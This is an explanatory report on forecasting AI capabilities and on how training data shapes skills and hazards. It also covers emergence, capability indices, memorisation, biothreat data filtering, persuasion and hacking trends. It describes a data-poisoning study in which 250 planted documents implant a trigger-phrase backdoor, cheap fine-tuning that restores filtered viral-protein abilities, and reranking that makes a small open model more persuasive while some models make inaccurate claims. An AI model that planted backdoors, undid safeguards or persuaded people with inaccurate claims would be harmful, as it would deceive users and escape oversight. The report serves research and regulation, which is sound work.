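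Their argument is convincing for arithmetic, but the jumps can still be harmful. Someone breaking into a computer network needs every step to work, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. Forecasters could use the argument to predict that score by measuring p, the chance of getting each step right, in small models and extending the trend. But small errors in p grow quickly with the number of steps. If the true value is 0.90 and a forecaster could be off by 0.03 either way, the predicted success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 48% on ten steps, and from 0.1% to 2.7% on fifty. Real tasks also don't fit the formula exactly, since a model can notice a mistake and correct it, or misunderstand the goal and get every step wrong.

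### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues replied by comparing models by loss instead of size. They trained models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on the same text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

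They also explain why a smooth metric can mislead. One such metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. On a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that ignores the questions and always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5. A model that also ignores the questions but gives every option 25% gets 0.75, half the first model's score, although it is no better at answering them. A gradual improvement in the Brier score before the jump may therefore show only that the models have become less overconfident.

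Even if every developer measured loss on the same text, one loss threshold might not suit all their models. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which loss corresponded to capability across different model sizes and designs only when the pretraining data stayed the same. Regulators therefore can't assume that the figure of 2.2 applies to another company's models. Researchers also found that figure only after some models had passed it, which is too late for a rule meant to be in place before any model does.

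Some tasks may be impossible for a small model regardless of the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a counterexample to the idea that every jump in capability is an illusion, although few everyday tasks are likely to have such a sharp limit.

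More recent experiments suggest that some abilities arrive partly by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to the correct token, which is a continuous metric, and still found sharp jumps, both during training and between models of different sizes. The timing also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. The paper suggests this happens because the model has to learn to pick out a few relevant tokens from a long text, and finding that pattern takes some luck. Transplanting a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use, made the ability appear earlier than it would have naturally.

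These were the Pythia models, which are small by today's standards, and chance may matter less in larger models. If it does matter, a forecast for a given amount of compute should be a probability, and a developer that trains its largest model once sees only one of the possible outcomes.

Detecting during training that an ability is about to appear may be easier than predicting it before training starts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for internal changes that precede a known ability. Across 80 runs with small models, the warning typically came 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. If the warning came on day 50 of a run, for example, the ability would follow on about day 60. The rule then worked in all five runs of a configuration that Howe had not used before. The study has a single author and covers only abilities whose precursors researchers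 already understand. A law could still use such a method by requiring checks during training, when a developer can stop the run.

Other researchers doubt that there are many separate abilities to forecast. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a model that becomes good at following examples in a prompt will seem to gain dozens of skills at once. Forecasters would then have fewer things to predict, but a mistake about in-context learning would affect their forecasts for all of those skills.

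### Attempts to forecast scores

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. To deal with the all-or-nothing problem, it predicted not the pass rate itself but the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a power law.

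OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart showing a very close forecast for the third-easiest group, but it didn't give a numerical error. According to the report, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. This was an achievement, but for a skill that OpenAI already knew it wanted and could test in small models. OpenAI also warned in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

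Results from other teams are mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which test accuracy followed simple power laws in compute, which made extrapolation reliable under controlled conditions. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, even after the numbers had been transformed to make a straight line more likely. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

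Both findings can be right. A team that keeps its data and methods fixed while it increases compute can often predict its own next result. Developers of commercial models, however, usually change the data, training methods and post-training from one model to the next, and a regulator has to apply the same threshold to all of these models. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes that a well-chosen metric reduces the irregularities but doesn't remove them.

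In late 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers use loss as a shared safety metric. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when its loss reached about 0.76. (OpenAI measures loss on its own test text, so this figure isn't comparable with the 2.2 above.) Pachocki expects further leaps at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

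OpenAI can measure its own models in detail, yet it claims to know only roughly when the next leap will come, and not what it will consist of. Even the timing is uncertain. Mowshowitz objects that the lower loss may not have caused the success in mathematics, because OpenAI was improving everything else at the same time. The release does show that developers can compare losses if they agree on a test. Microsoft used OpenAI's text, split it into tokens the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

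### Why one model improves at many tasks together

General ability is easier to predict than any single skill. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of about 100 existing public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could reproduce the whole table of scores.

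A single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in test scores between models, and three components together for about 97%. The main component is a common factor, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well on every test. Within each model family, this factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though families differed in how much of it they gained from the same amount of compute.

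Ruan and colleagues then used models trained with up to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to predict the scores of stronger models, including on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The scores followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. Predictions were more accurate when based on the models' general abilities than on compute alone. Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly were therefore predictable, at least with a suitable test and many models to compare.

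The common factor undermines regulation based on a model's intended purpose, because declaring a purpose doesn't confine improvements to it. A developer that uses ten times the compute to make a model better at drafting contracts will probably also make it better at tutoring and programming, and may unintentionally make it better at breaking into computers.

The 80% figure depends on which models are in the sample, though. Age explains most of the differences in how well people read, climb stairs and do sums in a group of toddlers and adults, but very little in a group of adults. Similarly, the 100 models ranged from tiny to very large, which makes a common factor look strong. Among the best models, the differences between skills matter more. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Claude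 Fable 5.1 (166 against 164), but a lower score in software engineering (164 against 167).

The factor also reflects only what the tests measure. A rare and dangerous skill could show up almost entirely in the few per cent of variation in scores that the factor doesn't explain, or the tests might not measure it at all.

### How fast capability has grown

Epoch AI builds on the same idea to measure progress over time. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale and requires at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

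| Model | Release | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Set by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year.

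The trend has passed at least one small test. Epoch fitted it to models released up to 9 June 2026. Extending the line to early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a score of 165, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. Astra scored 166. That is an impressive forecast of a general score, but it doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do when it scores 170, the line's value for 1 January 2027.

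In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people five hours, not to how long the model works.

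Horizons can grow so quickly partly because a modest improvement in reliability makes much longer tasks possible. By the earlier arithmetic, a model that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row, while a model that gets 99% right has an even chance of completing about 69.

Progress has been faster than some people who study it closely expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

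That estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and a test can't separate good models from very good ones when they all get close to full marks. By May, METR was warning on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

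In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This pattern fits how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

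Results from ordinary work are also lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for coding the software that runs finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

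Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. That is probably right about the current level of performance, but OpenAI's figure for the two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March, so performance on real work is rising quickly too.

### Time and compute

The ECI and METR's horizons show how capability has changed over time, but other things changed besides training compute. The effect of compute is easier to see among models that a developer released together. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, and they score 115, 125 and 129 on the ECI. The largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scored roughly 14 points higher, though the margins of error are wide.

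Other comparisons show large gains without much more pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133, and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 140. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 from the same pretrained model as V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's new figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet their ECI scores are 27 points apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress between the two models to post-training and reasoning. The loss figures may be imprecise, because OpenAI says it used only a small amount of test text.

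The clearest recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

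## What the training data contributes to skills and to hazards

The formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, includes the number of training tokens but not their content, so models trained with similar compute can have different skills. Meta used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 2 70B, which writes text and answers questions. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, for ESM3, a model for designing proteins such as enzymes that appears to fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

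Much smaller differences in data can matter too. To measure their effect, researchers train two models from scratch with the same design, size and number of tokens, but leave one subject out of the second model's data. If the second model does clearly worse on that subject, the missing text is almost certainly the cause. Researchers can't establish this from trends over time, because too much else changes along with the data.

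In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested both on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The experiment clearly shows that removing the documents caused the drop, but the drop was only about three percentage points because even the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject.

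### Memorised text

The most direct thing a model can take from its training data is the text itself, word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and share one public training set of 825 gigabytes. Three things made exact recall more common:

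- Size: a model with ten times the parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Duplication: models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but often completed those that occurred hundreds of times.
- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

The percentages are high because the team chose many passages that occur repeatedly in the training data. They estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

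To test whether a larger model might simply be better at guessing how a passage continues, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of that gap must come from the difference in training data.

Newer measurements show a less regular pattern. *Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts increased memorisation in multilingual models and that larger models usually memorised more, though the largest version of mT5 was an exception. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. Yet researchers have recovered whole copyrighted books almost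 word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). A model's average rate of memorisation is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a particular book it has memorised.

Whether a model can reproduce its training text matters in the dozens of copyright lawsuits over AI training. An author has a stronger claim if a model can reproduce her book than if it only learned something about plots from it. If the model's parameters contain the book, a court may also have to decide whether the model itself is a copy. If it is, each download of an open model could count as distributing the book.

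Memorisation also threatens privacy, since researchers have extracted phone numbers and other personal information from language models. Auditors may miss such cases because some memorised text appears only after a long prompt taken from the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates, but Carlini and colleagues found that models memorised even some passages with only a few copies. Training repeatedly on the same text because new text is scarce probably increases memorisation.

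### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the facts it has learned, not exact quotations. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning such facts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model by the usual formula. Their strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on biological threats. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a short final stage. Much of that text was harmless, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models were trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

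O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because a model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always picking the longest of the four answers. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The team saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

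The filter also made the knowledge harder to restore. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, because the model already had the knowledge and had only learned to refuse. The filtered models had much more to learn, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

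That does not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

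The cause of the resistance is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtered model's advantage can vanish without any change in what either model initially knows, so the missing data may not be what makes the model resistant. The paper's runs were far shorter than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000 steps. But they are a good reason not to assume that filtering guarantees resistance.

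A filter also fails if the user supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. An agent with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but a novice may need help to understand a difficult paper, and the model can still provide it. A safeguard added after pretraining stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the models.

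### Larger models and finer filters

Experiments so far suggest that a filter that works on a small model will also work on a larger one, although the larger model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes only the medical words and phrases within them.

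At the largest size, the model trained with the finer filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With the document filter, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute. Both filters had a greater effect on larger models. With the finer filter, the largest model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, while its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. A compute threshold would count all the compute used to train such a model, although most of it added almost nothing to the model's medical ability.

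The classifier that selects text for removal doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to work on real documents. Rathi and Radford found that with enough pretraining compute, a poor classifier still worked well if they set it to remove more text. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added a second classifier that had scored best on artificial test documents, and the combined filter slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons.

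A model's dangerous knowledge may depend heavily on a small part of its training text. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on a software library for tracing what a model learned from which data, fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biological threats. It then repeated the run without the 10% of tokens that its method rated most influential. Removing those tokens raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

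All this evidence comes from small models, and some of it concerns medicine. *DETER* (2026), a later study that combines filtering with training steps that suppress medical knowledge, used models of up to about 1 billion parameters and cautions that its trends may not extend to real hazards or larger models. Medicine is also a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and a few dangerous steps in an otherwise ordinary chemistry paper could be much harder to pick out than medical text.

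Developers also have a reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies quality filters, which remove badly written or irrelevant pages, and finds that large enough models can tolerate such pages and even learn from them. As fresh text runs short, a company may therefore relax its quality filters. Discarding one document in twelve, as the safety filter in *Deep Ignorance* does, would then look like a bigger loss.

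### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Leaving out data has become the usual safeguard for biological models. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of language. According to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026), its training data contained 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants.

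The exclusion is meant to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. Developers of biological models typically publish the parameters, so they can't monitor who uses a model or for what. They also can't rely on training it to refuse, as they would with a chatbot, because a string of DNA doesn't reveal the user's intentions. The exclusion can also make the model less useful for work on vaccines.

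Other researchers have since tried to restore Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning it on the genomes excluded from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Black and colleagues in which this improved some potentially dangerous abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) ran similar tests on a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and treated the exclusion as a controlled starting point. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much ability the exclusion removed or how much of it fine-tuning restored.

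Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the data. The models used the design of ESM-2 and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering reduced performance on the filtered material more in larger models.

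But retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's increase in loss on viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that performance on the mutation test had declined. A developer that reports only the average across virus families could therefore make its model seem safer than it is.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing, and performance on other proteins fell only slightly. The compute required rose with model size but stayed well under 1% of the compute used for pretraining, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

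### A few hundred planted documents

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Someone could plant documents there to give future models a hidden fault, an attack called data poisoning. Until recently, most researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. On that assumption, the attack would become harder as models grew, because larger models use more data.

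In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 planted documents were enough to implant a fault at every size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team planted them in fine-tuning data.

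The faulty model produced gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and otherwise behaved normally. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated faults would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the fault survives the post-training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

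The largest model in the poisoning study took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/500 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The number of documents needed to poison a model may therefore not stay constant for the models that regulators worry about most. If it does, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to plant the same 250 documents. Developers can search their data for such documents, but a filter that catches 99% of harmful text could miss enough of them to poison the model.

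### Hateful and toxic text

A larger dataset can also contain a higher proportion of hateful text. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of captioned images, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the second of which has about five times as many image-caption pairs. The team used an automatic classifier to score the captions for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. All three were more common in the larger collection, whatever cut-off score the team used. A companion audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), reports the same pattern and finds that hateful speech was the most common of the three.

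Size may not be the reason the larger dataset contains more hate. Both datasets came from Common Crawl, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger one drew more heavily on Common Crawl's low-quality parts. With only two datasets to compare, nobody can separate the effect of size from the effect of page selection. A developer that selects pages carefully might well build a larger dataset with less hate.

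Removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model safer, either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 in which models trained on data with less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One explanation is that a model needs examples of abuse to learn to recognise and reject it. Filters against biological knowledge have been more successful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents, so a model can't work them out if those documents are missing. Insults and a willingness to help with crimes require no special knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost anywhere in its training data.

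This is still a hypothesis, but Rathi and Radford's results fit it. Their models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably when medical text was missing from the pretraining data. If the hypothesis is right, filtering is a promising defence against help with weapons but a weak one against harassment.

### What regulators can see of the data

Companies reveal little about how they filter training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the data for its open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found similar statements from several developers, but no precise account of what they had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

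The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 for the training data summary that the AI Act requires. Providers have to identify large public datasets, describe licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the web domains they took the most content from, which means the top 10% for a large company. They also have to describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

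A newspaper can use the summary to find out whether a company trained on its articles. The summary is much less informative about the hazards that come from data. Research papers on viruses are legal, so a provider can complete the template without stating whether it kept them. Planted documents could be on websites too small to appear in the list, and the list doesn't show how often a passage was repeated.

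The Commission's AI Office can see more than the public because it may request technical documentation of how the provider obtained, selected and filtered its data, though some open models are exempt. Even a full description would not establish what the filter achieved, because that requires an unfiltered model for comparison, and no company is likely to train a second model above 10^25 FLOP for the purpose. The AI Office could ask for results from pairs of small models instead. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, small models would have understated a filter's effect on larger ones, but the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

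## How dangerous capabilities in biology, hacking and persuasion grow

New models are usually better at hacking than older ones, but that doesn't show that compute made them better, because the developer has probably also changed the training data, the post-training and the tools. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers have to compare models that differ in as little else as possible. If a hazard still rises with compute in those comparisons, a law that singles out models by compute targets the right ones. But if the hazard rises only from one year's models to the next, the law may be relying on something that just happens to grow at the same time.

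Researchers have come close to running the right experiment on commercial-scale language models only for persuasion, not for hacking or biology.

### Persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade them of an assigned position, and they rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team measured the effect as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

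The models' pretraining compute ranged from 7 × 10^21 FLOP to an estimated 5 × 10^26. To isolate the effect of scale, the team gave a set of open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.83 percentage points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including commercial ones, the increase was 1.59 points.

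So persuasiveness rises with compute when post-training stays the same. The comparison is imperfect because the open models came from two families, Qwen and Llama, with different training data. The two models trained with the most compute in the first experiment were both Llama models, so their data may account for some of the increase.

But other changes had larger effects. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.50 points more than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to differ only in post-training. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times the compute for the same gain. Starting from GPT-4o's estimated training compute, that would take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times the estimate for Grok 4.

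Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the team found no reliable link between compute and persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1, although compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 probably took over five times as much compute and Grok 3 about twelve times as much. The gain from ten times the compute was about 1.4 points smaller among these models than among the open models (95% interval 0.1 to 2.8).

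Some of the other methods required very few resources. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6, or 27% more. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The team also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and anyone can download it.

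More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent information made more of them without becoming more persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, compared models with people rather than with one another. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in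 their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team slowed the AI down and made it write replies of human length, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect.

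This makes compute look like an even weaker guide to the hazard, since small models can also write 300 words faster than any debater. The team tested only leading commercial models, and a small model might run out of convincing things to write, but the 2025 result for Llama 3.1 8B suggests that this limit isn't severe.

In another experiment, the AI or professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. So AI can also persuade people to give money, at least small amounts that they have just received.

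The effects faded, however. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading wouldn't matter to a campaign that reached voters the day before an election, but the campaign would still have to hold their attention. The study's participants were paid to take part, and their political conversations with the AI typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more time than most voters are likely to give a campaign's chatbot.

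### Hacking

The best public evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates a time horizon like METR's, but usually for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

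AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the trend doesn't come from letting newer models work for longer. But the models differ in training compute, data and post-training, and we can't tell from the trend how much each one contributed. The latest horizons are also imprecise, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

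A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pace, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the model could use ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. By this measure, the model's hacking ability more than tripled with no additional training compute.

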